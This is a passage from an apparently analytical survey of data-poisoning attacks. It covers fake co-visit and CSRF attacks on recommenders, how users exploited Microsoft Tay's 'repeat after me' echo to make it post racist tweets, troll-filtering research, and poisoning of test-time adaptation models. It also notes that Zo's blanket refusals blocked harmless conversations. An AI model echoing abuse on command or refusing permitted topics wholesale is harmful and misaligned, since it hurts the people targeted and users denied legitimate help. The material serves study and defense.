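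Such lists depend on implicit signals, meaning that the site records what people view or buy instead of asking for ratings. A commenter on Linden's post thought Amazon was relatively immune to recommendation spam because it relied mostly on purchases, which are expensive to fake. Views cost almost nothing to fake, and many sites count them even from visitors who haven't logged in.

Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, studied lists of the "people who viewed this also viewed" kind. The site counts how often people visit each pair of items together. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of such co-visits and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the items' total visits, a formula that YouTube had published gives the similarity

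$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_i\,w_j}$$

On the page of video $i$, $w_i$ is the same for every candidate $j$, so the ranking depends on $w_{ij}/w_j$, the share of $j$'s views that came together with a view of $i$. This favours unpopular videos. Suppose the last video on the list has 50,000 views, 1,000 of them (2%) together with $i$. A target video with 1,000 views and no co-visits needs only 21 fake co-visits to overtake it, since they raise its share to $21/1021$, slightly more than 2%.

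Yang, Gong and Cai report that Amazon's published formula divides by $\sqrt{w_i w_j}$ instead. With the same numbers, the attacker would need 152 fake co-visits. YouTube also excluded videos with very few views, so the target needed enough views before it could appear anywhere.

The number of fake visits needed grows faster than the number of lists, because every fake visit raises the target's total views and so lowers its share on all the other lists. If every list has a cut-off of 2% and each fake visit pairs the target with one other video, entering 10 lists takes a little over 250 fake visits and entering 40 takes over 4,000. Entering 50 is impossible, because 50 shares of more than 2% would add up to more than 100%. The attacker has to choose lists that are both easy to enter and popular, and Yang, Gong and Cai treat this choice as an optimisation problem.

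They then attacked real services. In three weeks, using one ordinary computer, they got 20 videos onto YouTube's lists. On average, each appeared next to more than 200 other videos, which together had more than 600,000 past views. That figure doesn't measure how many people later saw or clicked on the promoted videos. The attacks also worked on eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. These attacks are much stronger evidence than a simulation, because the researchers didn't control the recommenders or know all of their rules.

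An attacker can also poison a single person's recommendations without any fake accounts. Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Take This Personally*, call this a pollution attack. It uses cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send hidden requests to another site:

1. The victim opens a page that contains the attacker's code.
2. The code makes the browser request certain videos or products from a site where the victim has a viewing history.
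3. The site records the requests as the victim's own activity.
4. It starts recommending the attacker's item to the victim.

Xing and colleagues demonstrated this attack on three services, which Yang, Gong and Cai identify as YouTube, Amazon and Google search. Neither the user nor the provider would notice it. The attack is hard to carry out on a large scale because each victim has to load the code. But it defeats any defense that looks for suspicious accounts, since the account belongs to a real person with a real history.

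### Recommenders that learn vectors

Many later systems don't compare users or items directly. In matrix factorisation, the system learns a short list of numbers, or vector, for every user and every item. It predicts a rating by multiplying the two vectors: $\hat r_{u,i} = p_u \cdot q_i$. A common way to learn from a new rating $r$ is to adjust the item's vector slightly. If the rating comes from a fake user $f$, the adjustment is

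$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \eta\,(r - p_f \cdot q_i)\,p_f$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The prediction for any other user $u$ then changes by $\eta\,(r - p_f\cdot q_i)\,(p_u \cdot p_f)$. The last factor measures how similar $u$ is to the fake user, so the neighbours are back, even though the system never looks for them.

As a small example of a segment attack, suppose the fake user has the vector $(1, 0)$, where the first number represents a taste for horror and the second a taste for gardening. He gives 5 to a film for which the system predicted 2, and the step size is 0.05. The prediction rises by 0.135 for a horror fan with the vector $(0.9, 0.1)$, but by only 0.015 for a gardener with the vector $(0.1, 0.9)$.

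A neural recommender replaces the simple multiplication with a network, whose weights all users share. A fake rating can then affect people in ways that nobody can read off a formula. An attacker can find good fake ratings by experiment instead. He trains his own copy of the recommender, called a surrogate, on whatever data he can collect. He then looks for the fake data $X'$ that promotes the target most after the surrogate has retrained:

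$$\max_{X'}\; G\big(\theta^\star(X')\big), \qquad \theta^\star(X') = \arg\min_\theta\; L(\theta;\, X \cup X')$$

Here $X$ is the honest data, $L$ is the training loss, $\theta^\star$ is the trained weights, and $G$ is the number of genuine users who would see the target. Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker faced the same difficulty with the water-plant detector, because his data affected the outcome only through training. A surrogate also has to resemble the real system closely enough for the attack to work on the real one.

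Researchers have studied attacks on the main types of recommender. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) covered systems that represent users and items as a network of links, and by 2021 researchers had also attacked deep-learning recommenders. For many of these attacks, they assumed that the attacker knew the algorithm and its past training data. An outsider who has to crawl the site for this information may not get enough of it.

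Papers from 2024 that cite *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* include work on more efficient ways to retrain the surrogate and on attacks by several cooperating agents. Another develops a defense based on adversarial training, which deliberately disturbs the model during training so that it learns to tolerate disturbances. Practitioners still describe the threat in much the same terms as in 2004. In *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Data Skeptic, Walmart engineer Aditya Chichani discusses attackers who create many fake profiles to promote their own items or sabotage competitors, and identifies collaborative filtering as the main weak point.

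Some newer recommenders also use language models to read titles and descriptions. A seller who rewrites a description to get a higher score is evading the model, not poisoning it. But the extra clicks the item attracts become training data, so the rewritten description can also end up poisoning the model at the next update.

The evidence on neural recommenders comes mostly from experiments, and the companies that run the largest ones have little reason to disclose successful attacks. The YouTube experiment shows that outsiders could steer a large recommender in 2017, but its calculations rely on co-visit counts, so we can't use them to estimate how many fake clicks it would take to steer a neural recommender in 2026.

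### Finding, limiting and pricing fake users

One defense looks for profiles that don't resemble those of real people. Williams and colleagues trained a classifier on artificial attacks, using measurements such as

$$\mathrm{WDA}_u = \sum_{i} \frac{|r_{u,i} - \bar r_i|}{n_i}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average rating of item $i$, $n_i$ is the number of ratings it has, and the sum covers everything user $u$ has rated. Giving 1 to a film with an average of 3.6 adds 0.26 to the total if ten people have rated the film, but only 0.0026 if a thousand have. A segment profile rates dozens of obscure films far too low, so its total is large.

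Williams and colleagues don't expect to catch every attacker. They hope that fake profiles realistic enough to escape detection will also be less effective. An attacker would then need more of them, and a large attack is easier to notice.

Other detectors compare profiles with each other. Attack profiles that come from one recipe tend to be highly correlated, and principal component analysis can group them together. Cheng and Hurley (2009), in *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems*, responded by designing attacks with more varied profiles. Even with varied profiles, an attacker has to change an item's predictions to promote it. Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, look at the effect of the ratings by checking for suspicious shifts in an item's vector. They report that this works in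 various scenarios, including some in which the attacker disguises the profiles.

An operator can also limit the influence of new accounts. In the example with five genuine neighbours, the fake users held 42% of the weight. If new accounts could hold at most 10%, the fraction would rise only from $-1$ to $0.9(-1) + 0.1(2) = -0.7$. As with the centroid detector, limiting the attacker's share caps the damage however many accounts he opens. But the limit doesn't help with items that only new accounts have rated. For those, Lam and Riedl suggest starting with ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers.

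O'Donovan and Smyth (2006), in *Is Trust Robust?*, tested systems that give more weight to users whose ratings have predicted other people's ratings well. Fake profiles agree with each other, so they can raise each other's trust scores. Depending on how a system calculates trust, the scores can either weaken an attack or strengthen it. A simpler rule would be to give older accounts more weight. An attacker would then need time to let accounts age or money to buy old ones. But the rule would also give honest newcomers less influence, and the system would take longer to adapt to new fashions.

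The most direct defense is to make each account or action harder or more expensive to produce. Lam and Riedl mention CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups, and Mobasher and colleagues suggest limiting how fast a user can build up a profile. If a system relies on purchases, each fake signal costs money, though a seller who buys his own product gets most of it back. Yang, Gong and Cai propose withholding information instead, by showing only a rough range for a video's views. In their simulations, this weakened the attack significantly because the attacker could no longer calculate how many co-visits he needed.

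All these defenses have trouble telling manipulation from enthusiasm. When a fantasy author publishes a new book, hundreds of fans may open accounts in the same week, give it 5 stars, and rate the same few other fantasy novels highly. Their profiles are new, similar to each other, and include an extreme rating for one item, like those in a segment attack. Su, Zeng and Chen (2005), in *Finding Group Shilling in Recommendation System*, treat coordinated groups as a separate form of attack, but fan clubs coordinate too. The 4chan users who gave CNN's app one star were real people, and some may have actually disliked the app.

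A recommender's operator can't look up whether somebody really loved a film, so a held-out check has no correct answers to compare with, whereas a spam filter's operator can usually ask the recipient whether a message was spam. One long-term MovieLens user was convinced that people frequently shilled new films there. Lam and Riedl looked hard for ratings that fit this suspicion and found none, which could mean that nobody had tried or that the shills' ratings looked like those of early fans.

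## Microsoft's Tay chatbot

Fake ratings and false spam reports change how a system ranks or sorts other people's content. A chatbot writes its own messages, so people who manipulate it can immediately see the result and share it. The best-known example is Tay, which Microsoft released in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages on Twitter. Users got Tay to post racist messages, but there is only weak evidence that it learned anything from them, even though commentators often describe it as a program that Twitter users taught to be racist.

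### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft's research division and its Bing team launched Tay on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe on the morning of 23 March. They gave it the personality of a young American woman and aimed it at 18-to-24-year-olds in the United States. Tay told jokes, played games and commented on users' photos. Fortune (2016) quotes Microsoft's pitch: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

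The same day, users of /pol/, a section of the message board 4chan known for provoking people, opened a thread about Tay. They and others asked it about race, Hitler and conspiracy theories, and shared screenshots of the results. Within hours, Tay had posted tweets endorsing Hitler, calling the Moon landings a hoax and insulting Zoe Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online harassment. Microsoft suspended the account about 16 hours after launch and spent hours deleting the worst tweets.

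By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute. Other sources give 93,000 or 95,000, and the deletions may explain some of the difference.

On 25 March, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He promised to keep Tay offline until the company could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, Microsoft put it back online by accident during a test. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft quickly took it offline again.

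### The echo

If a user told Tay "repeat after me", it tweeted what the user typed next. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) attributes many of Tay's worst responses to this function, which could apparently repeat almost anything.

Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed how users discovered Tay's echo on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). The first 4chan thread began at 11:00. For hours its users provoked Tay more or less at random, with some funny results but, in Thomas's view, no lasting damage. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found the echo by chance, and five minutes later somebody posted instructions for using it on 4chan.

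Echoing a user's text doesn't teach the system anything, so it is closer to evasion than to poisoning. It would be poisoning only if Tay stored the repeated text and used it in later conversations. Thomas first wrote that it did, but withdrew the claim in an update after searching for examples and finding none.

It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft programmed Tay to repeat what users said or Tay learned to do so from data. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) describes the behavior as built in, and Walker (2016) blames "a poorly conceived piece of programming". Both accounts are plausible, since many older chatbots repeated what users typed to keep a conversation going.

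In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas thought he had found the origin of Tay's "repeat after me" function in ALICE, an open-source chatbot that follows hand-written rules. One published set of ALICE's rules covers both "repeat after me" and "repeat this", but its reply to "repeat after me" is a refusal to play word games. When Thomas tried a public version of ALICE, "repeat this" produced an echo, while "repeat after me" produced only three dots. His evidence shows that echo rules were available to chatbot developers, but not that Tay used ALICE's.

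Thomas wrote that he had no access to Tay's code and might be wrong, but *Repeat After Me*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, credits him with reverse-engineering the bot and proving that attackers had used a back door.

### Offensive replies that were not echoes

The echo can't explain all of Tay's offensive replies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The conversation had been unremarkable until then, according to an article from The Verge in the AI Incident Database, an archive of reports on AI failures. A reporter for MIT Technology Review joked on Twitter that Tay hadn't told her whether it preferred Katy Perry or Taylor Swift, and Tay replied with a crude sentence about Swift and rape. Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made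 up.

IEEE Spectrum treats the Gervais reply as proof that Tay had absorbed language from the trolls and repeated it unprompted. The reply shows that Tay could produce something offensive without echoing a user, but not where the words came from. Thomas thought it looked like a typical computer-generated sentence, linking Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism because these words often occur together in a large body of text. People had been arguing online about Hitler and atheism for years before Tay existed.

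Smerity argues in *TayAndYou* that Tay was toxic before it had any contact with the internet. Microsoft had built Tay mainly from anonymised public data, with added material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Hobson reports that Microsoft said its developers had "cleaned and filtered" the data. But filtering rarely removes everything offensive, and it can't remove an offensive sentence that the system assembles from harmless words.

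The volume of tweets makes this explanation more plausible. If one reply in a thousand had been offensive because of the original data alone, Tay would have posted 96 offensive tweets in 16 hours. Thousands of people were looking for such tweets and shared only those. Some of the screenshots may also have left out the message Tay was replying to. Thomas points out that journalists were using screenshots posted by trolls, and that without the original threads nobody could rule out that Tay was repeating a user's words.

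Users had other ways to get offensive material from Tay without teaching it anything. Neff and Nagy describe people sending pictures that led Tay's photo-commenting feature to make inappropriate remarks about Hitler. The developers had also designed Tay to be unpredictable and to have opinions, so it is hard to tell which opinions it learned from trolls and which came from its design.

### What "learning" might have meant

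Microsoft promised that Tay would learn, which could have meant several things, including adapting to each user. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that Tay built a "simple profile" of each person, including nickname, gender, favourite food and relationship status, and began to match that person's language. A troll who changed only his own profile would have affected only his own conversations.

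Tay may also have learned by adding to a store of replies. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, write that Tay and its Chinese predecessor Xiaoice could search recorded conversations for a situation like the current one and rank the possible answers. If Tay added new tweets to this store, it could later send one user's message to someone else as an answer, without any change to a model's weights. Answers to unusual questions would be the easiest to poison, like rare words in a spam filter, because the store would hold few others. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay, called it a search engine and denied that it was AI. Nobody can check the claim, but it fits Neff and Nagy's description.

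The third possibility is that Microsoft retrained a shared model on users' messages during the day. People usually mean this when they cite Tay as a case of poisoning, but it has the least direct evidence. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) explains that Microsoft designed the system to incorporate text from its conversations, but questions whether "learning" is the right word for that. Dennis Mortensen, who ran another AI company, said in a news report in the AI Incident Database that Tay took in new data "on an ongoing basis", but he had no obvious way of knowing how it did so.

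The order of events on 23 March is weak evidence against Tay having learned quickly from users. If abuse alone could change Tay within hours, 4chan users should have managed it before they discovered that Tay would echo them. However, a delayed update could have hidden the effect of their earlier abuse. Tay's return on 30 March is also ambiguous. It tweeted about drugs almost immediately, before anyone had much time to teach it, but Microsoft may have restored a version that had learned from users a week earlier.

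Even an obvious change in Tay's answers doesn't prove that it learned. At first, Tay seemed to support Gamergate, a campaign of harassment against women in the games industry. Later it gave several people nearly identical replies condemning Gamergate. The Washington Post suspected that Microsoft's staff had intervened, while Thomas attributed the replies to an anti-trolling rule. In either case, the replies probably came from an employee.

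### Records that would settle the dispute

Microsoft could answer most of these questions from its own records, if it kept them. For each offensive tweet, the records would need to show the message that prompted it, the part of the program that produced it, and the source and date of any text it reused. A sentence that first appeared in a user's tweet at noon on 23 March would suggest that Tay learned it from users, while one from an old forum post would suggest that it came from the original data.

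Saved copies of the system would allow a more direct test. Testers would put the same harmless questions to each copy from new accounts, many times over, because Tay's answers varied. They would also build a third copy by replaying the day's messages without the abusive ones. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Cause of the offensive output | Copy from before launch | Copy from shutdown | Copy rebuilt without abusive messages |
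|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Offensive only on command | Offensive only on command | Offensive only on command |
| Shared learning from users | Harmless | Offensive | Harmless |
| Data gathered before launch | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive |

Tay's replies to new accounts help show whether trolls changed its behavior for everyone, because new accounts have no profile. If only the trolls' own accounts received offensive answers, Tay had adapted to those individuals and nothing shared across users had changed.

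Tay's code would show whether its response to "repeat after me" was built in. Testers could also ask the earliest version to repeat a long string of nonsense. Perfect repetition would strongly suggest a built-in rule, because a system that had only learned how people respond to the phrase would probably make mistakes.

Thomas quotes a developer who did have logs. His chatbot became racist a day or two after he switched it on, and he used the logs to trace this to one particularly hateful user. He left the bot running, and over several months the racism became less frequent as the bot learned from other people, though it never quite disappeared. This is only an anecdote from a web forum, but it is a clearer case of users poisoning a chatbot than Tay.

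### Microsoft's account

Microsoft described the problem in different ways over two days. It first said, as Fortune reported, that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A spokesperson then told eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*) that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March, Lee wrote that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability. The first statement suggests that Tay learned the inappropriate responses, while the other two are at least as consistent with Tay echoing what users wrote.

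Lee attributed the vulnerability to a "critical oversight for this specific attack", but he didn't say what the team had overlooked. He also wrote that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. Some filtering clearly existed, because questions about Eric Garner, a Black man killed by New York police in 2014, drew safe, prepared answers.

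Such filters work only for topics that developers anticipate, and Microsoft apparently didn't apply them to echoed text. Thomas argued that if the echo was left over from early development, an ordinary review of the program's features should have found it, without anyone imagining a coordinated attack. He therefore thought better stress tests were the wrong remedy. He was guessing about Microsoft's procedures, but an unrestricted echo in a public chatbot is easy to recognise as a problem once somebody knows it is there.

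### Why Xiaoice fared better

Lee also pointed to Xiaoice, a chatbot Microsoft had released in China in 2014. Estimates of its audience in early 2016 range from 15 to 40 million people. Users sent it pictures of their meals and dogs, and often turned to it after losing a job or a partner. Microsoft had built Tay on Xiaoice's technology and hoped to repeat its success.

Neff and Nagy conclude that functionally similar code produced very different results in different social settings. Twitter had a well-known culture of harassment and pranks, and anyone could watch Tay's conversations there. The Chinese networks were less public, so a prankster had a smaller audience.

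This explanation is reasonable, but a difference in users' behavior is only one possible cause. The two chatbots also used different languages and data, and probably different filters. Failures are harder to see in private conversations, so Xiaoice may have produced offensive replies that nobody publicised. By 2016 it had also been running for well over a year, which gave Microsoft time to fix weaknesses one at a time.

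### Could Microsoft have seen it coming?

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue that Microsoft should have expected the abuse. They had warned in 2008 that everyone who designs, trains or deploys a learning system shares responsibility for the harm it causes. They argue that software that changes itself in response to the public will always have some vulnerability to such abuse, so its developers can't excuse themselves by saying they didn't know what it would do.

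Their most practical suggestion is human monitoring, at least for the first 24 hours. If employees had held back offensive tweets, the public wouldn't have seen them, and attackers wouldn't have known whether their efforts were working. Withholding feedback helps against spammers for the same reason. At Tay's average of 100 tweets a minute, ten reviewers checking ten each could have kept up, though not at every peak. Microsoft could also have slowed Tay down. But no human made the final decision on what Tay posted, according to another article in the AI Incident Database.

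They also list four general requirements for developers of such systems: a controlled environment for early learning, outside oversight like that of the review boards that approve experiments on people, openness about what the developers don't know, and more testing than ordinary software gets. They think a university review board would probably have objected to the Tay experiment.

Much of this argument assumes that learning caused the trouble. If the echo was a hand-written rule, the worst tweets came from an ordinary software feature, and the opacity of neural networks had little to do with them. That would make the charge of negligence stronger, because developers can find a rule by reading the code. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, thought Microsoft should have known better because the established state of the art was better, but she credited the company with taking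 responsibility for its mistake.

Neff and Nagy argue that Tay's tweets resulted from the actions of designers, users and software together. They call this symbiotic agency. They analysed 1,000 tweets about Tay that different people posted between 23 March and 6 April. Some users saw Tay as the victim of a cruel public, while others saw it as a threat and compared it to the Terminator. Neff and Nagy argue that both views are too simple.

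This describes the echo well, because a racist echo needs both a user who types the words and a program that posts them under Tay's name. The study can't explain Tay's other replies, because Neff and Nagy examined what people thought of Tay and say they didn't set out to explain how it worked. Their more useful point for designers is that users didn't share Microsoft's idea of what Tay was for. Microsoft had planned for entertainment, but many users treated Tay as a mirror of society, so they wanted to find out what it would say about politics and race.

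### Zo avoids the subject

Microsoft released a successor, Zo, in December 2016 and kept it active on social networks until 2019. According to IEEE Spectrum, Zo refused to discuss contentious subjects such as politics and religion. If a user persisted, it left the conversation with a line like "im better than u bye".

This made Zo less likely to offend, but it also blocked harmless conversations, such as those about going to a mosque or voting for the first time. A topic filter changes the conversation but not what the system learns, so it can hide the effects of poisoning without preventing it. Somebody has to keep adding new controversies to the filter's list of subjects.

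### Screening out trolls

Researchers at Meta studied how a chatbot could learn from helpful users while ignoring malicious ones. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test called SafetyMix, which uses messages that people had written and labelled as safe or unsafe for an earlier study. The researchers assigned about ten messages to each imaginary user and made half of these users trolls who gave false labels. They then trained a small neural network on 200 messages and tested whether it could recognise unsafe language in 1,000 correctly labelled ones.

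They modelled several kinds of troll. The standard troll reverses 80% of the labels. Others mark everything as safe, mark everything as unsafe, or label carelessly. A "gaslight troll" sends only abusive messages without obvious swear words and always marks them as safe.

One way to find false labels is to compare each label with the prediction of a model trained on other parts of the data, and to discard messages on which they disagree. This wastes useful information, because a person who gives one false label will probably give more. The researchers therefore also looked at each user's record. One of their methods, Soft PURR, scores a message $x$ as follows:

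$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability the model gives to the user's label, and $g$ is the average of these values for the user's other messages. $\alpha$ determines how much the message itself counts. Suppose a user marks a message as safe, but the model gives that label a probability of only 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the score is 0.65 if the user's other messages average 0.9, and 0.3 if they average 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep the message from the first user and reject it from the second.

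The method that worked best against most trolls discards all data from highly suspicious users and then removes individual suspicious messages from everyone else. The table shows the trained network's error rate, averaged so that safe and unsafe messages count equally. Random guessing would give 50%:

| Training data | Helpful users only | Standard trolls | Trolls who mark everything safe | Gaslight trolls |
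|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages removed | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Suspicious users and messages removed | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Troll data removed with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

User records helped a lot against the first two kinds of troll, but both filters made matters worse against gaslight trolls. The filter that judged messages one at a time caught only 12% of these trolls' messages, and most of what it removed came from helpful users. It probably failed because it learned from the same poisoned data, in which every example of subtle abuse was labeled "safe". A detector that labels its own training data has the same weakness. Ju and colleagues consider gaslight trolls realistic, and these trolls are the closest match to Tay's abusers, who presented abuse as ordinary conversation.

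The group also tested the idea on conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the American public. Paid reviewers rated 31% of a sample of users' messages as poor. They rated 42% of those poor messages, or about 13% of the sample, as rude or inappropriate. The researchers then had three reviewers judge each of 527 messages from 81 conversations. Soft PURR identified the bad messages better than a filter that ignored the user's record.

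For this test, Ju and colleagues used a classifier that others had trained on separate data, so the trolls couldn't corrupt it. They also didn't retrain BlenderBot 3 on the filtered conversations, so the result shows better detection but not a safer chatbot. They acknowledge that they didn't study repeated cycles of learning, in which errors might accumulate or correct themselves.

A method that relies on users' records is weak against a campaign like the one on 4chan, because if a thousand people each send one abusive message, there are no records to check. A patient troll could also behave well for a while and then exploit the good reputation, much as buyers of old accounts do on rating sites.

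Since 2022, the most widely used chatbots have generally kept their weights fixed during conversations. Many companies still use conversations and ratings to train later versions, but the delay lets them screen the data and test the new model before releasing it. Tay had no such delay and posted 100 tweets a minute. The simplest of Tay's problems, repeating offensive text on request, can still occur in chatbots that don't learn from users live.

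## Neural models that update their weights during inference

Some neural models change part of their own weights while they process an input, which leaves no time to screen what they learn from. In test-time adaptation, a trained model adjusts itself to the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. Researchers have tried this mostly on image classifiers, and they have also tried to poison it. A sequence model, such as a language model, can also have fast weights, which it rewrites as it processes a sequence and uses as a form of memory. There is much less evidence about how easily an attacker could poison fast weights.

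### Adapting a classifier to fog

An image classifier that learned from clear pictures does much worse in bad conditions. Cong, He and colleagues (2023) measured this on ResNet-18, a common network, in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*. It recognised 93% of clean test images, but only 64.8% of images with simulated fog and 19.2% of those with distorted contrast. Nobody has labelled the foggy images, so the operator can't simply retrain the network on them.

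TENT, a well-known adaptation method, uses the unlabelled images themselves. It takes them in batches of, say, 200:

1. At many points in the network, it standardises the internal signals: $\hat z = (z-\mu)/\sigma$. An ordinary network uses an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ from its training data. TENT uses those of the current batch, which removes some of the effect of the fog.
2. The network multiplies each standardised signal by a scale $\gamma$, adds a shift $\beta$, and eventually gives every class $c$ a probability $p_c$.
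3. TENT calculates the entropy of each prediction, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is low when the network is confident.
4. It changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly to lower the average entropy. All other weights stay fixed, and the next batch meets the new values.

A prediction split 60/40 between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, and a 90/10 split has 0.33. Step 4 pushes predictions from the first towards the second, whether or not the favoured class is correct. Like a self-labelling anomaly detector, the network in effect supplies its own labels. This works well on data that nobody has tampered with. After 40 batches, TENT had raised accuracy to 85.4% on foggy images and 84.3% on images with distorted contrast.

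Test-time training, or TTT, gives the network a second task with a known answer. The system rotates each incoming image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the rotation. This training changes the part of the network that the main task also uses. A lighter method, DUA, changes only the averages and spreads in step 1, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

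### Attacking other people's images

Step 1 makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch. Suppose an internal signal has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across legitimate images. If 10 of the 200 images in a batch are malicious and each produces a value of 20, the batch average rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5. A legitimate image with a value of 1 would have kept that value after standardisation without the malicious images, but with them it becomes 0.

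*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack on models that update their weights during inference. The attacker, perhaps a malicious insider, knows the network's weights and can see everyone else's images in the batch. The attacker adds a few images and adjusts their pixels until the network gives a chosen wrong label to someone else's unaltered image.

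They tested the attack on standard collections of photographs with artificial blur, snow and similar damage. On ImageNet-C, ten malicious images in a batch of 200 succeeded in at least 92.8% of trials against each of the six adaptation methods. CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small images in ten classes, was harder to attack, with ten malicious images succeeding in about a quarter of trials and 40 in at least 82.9%. In an attack aimed at all users, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on honest ImageNet-C images from 48% to 79% for a method that uses only step 1.

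The malicious images can look almost identical to the originals. When Wu and colleagues limited the change in each pixel to 8 steps out of 255, an attack with 32 of these images still succeeded nearly 100% of the time on ImageNet-C.

Most of these experiments exploit only the batch's average and spread, which the next batch replaces. Poisoning is usually distinguished from evasion by whether the model still misbehaves after the attacker has gone, so this attack is closer to evasion. Unlike ordinary evasion, it causes errors on other people's inputs. An operator could avoid it by never mixing users in one batch, or by using a method that handles each image separately, though Wu and colleagues note that such methods usually perform worse.

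### Poison that outlasts the batch

Cong and colleagues studied attacks whose damage stays in the network. The attacker wants to lower accuracy for everyone. He can't see the network's weights or outputs, or control when his images arrive, but he knows which adaptation method the operator uses and trains a surrogate model on similar images.

The attacker prepares different poison for each method. Against TTT, he adds noise that makes the rotation task hard at all four angles. Against TENT, he looks for noise that makes the surrogate as uncertain as possible. Against DUA, he needs no surrogate, because random noise is enough to distort its averages.

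Their most striking result is that ten poisoned images cut a network's accuracy on clean pictures from 76.2% to 41.8%. (The paper's introduction attributes this drop to TTT, but the detailed results report it for DUA.) DUA's update rule shows how so few images can do so much. It keeps a running average of each signal:

$$\hat\mu_t = (1-w_t)\,\hat\mu_{t-1} + w_t\,\mu_t, \qquad w_t = 0.1\,(0.94)^t + 0.005$$

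Here $\mu_t$ is the average for the newest image, and $w_t$ is the weight DUA gives it. The first image gets a weight of almost 10%. After ten images, the averages from the training data retain only about 45% of the weight, so ten noisy images together count for more than the training set.

Later images count for much less, since $w_t$ falls towards 0.005. The ten-image result therefore applies to an attacker who reaches a newly started model. An attacker who arrives later can still do as much harm, but needs more images. At a weight of 0.005, 500 images replace about 92% of the old average. In the experiments, DUA's accuracy on blurred pictures was 44.4% when 500 poisoned images followed 500 clean ones, and 66.2% when the clean images came last.

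TTT was the easiest of the methods to poison, which Cong and colleagues attribute to the large number of weights it changes. Fifty poisoned images cut its accuracy on blurred images from about 64% to 31%. Training the model on 5,000 clean images first helped only a little. It raised accuracy by 8.5 points, but 100 poisoned images then lowered it by 22.6 points.

The damage was much smaller when unpoisoned images kept arriving during the attack. With half of the images poisoned, TTT's accuracy on clean images fell from 93.4% to 88.5%. When each batch had a 20% chance of being poisoned, TENT's accuracy fell by 2.9 points on clean images and 11.6 points on images with distorted contrast. Cong and colleagues also concede that the models inevitably recover once they receive enough unpoisoned data. Even so, a self-driving car that misreads road signs for a few minutes could cause an accident.

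### Attackers who know less

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that both 2023 studies made the attacker's job too easy. Wu's attacker can see the current weights and other users' images, which a cloud service would normally keep private. They also object that Cong's attacker delivers all the poisoned data before adaptation begins. The second objection is a little unfair, since Cong and colleagues also tested streams that mixed clean and poisoned data, but it applies to their largest reported drops.

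The attacker in the 2024 study knows only the network's original weights, which is realistic if the operator started from a public model. He can't test many versions of an image on the live system, as he could with a fixed model, because each query changes the weights. Instead, he keeps a private copy of the network and trains it to match the live system's answers to his own images. He then uses the copy to design new poisoned images.

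Su and colleagues tried two kinds of poisoned images. The first kind makes the network uncertain among all the wrong classes, which produces a large update in a bad direction. The second kind makes the network confident in a wrong class, so the images pass a filter that skips uncertain ones. This attack spreads the wrong answers over all classes, because a sudden increase in "frog" labels would look suspicious.

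The table shows error rates on honest images from CIFAR-10-C. Without any adaptation, the network's error rate was 43.8%.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Wu's attack, adapted | Cong's attack, adapted | Stronger of Su's two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| EATA, which skips uncertain images | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA, which averages its weights over time | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.1% |

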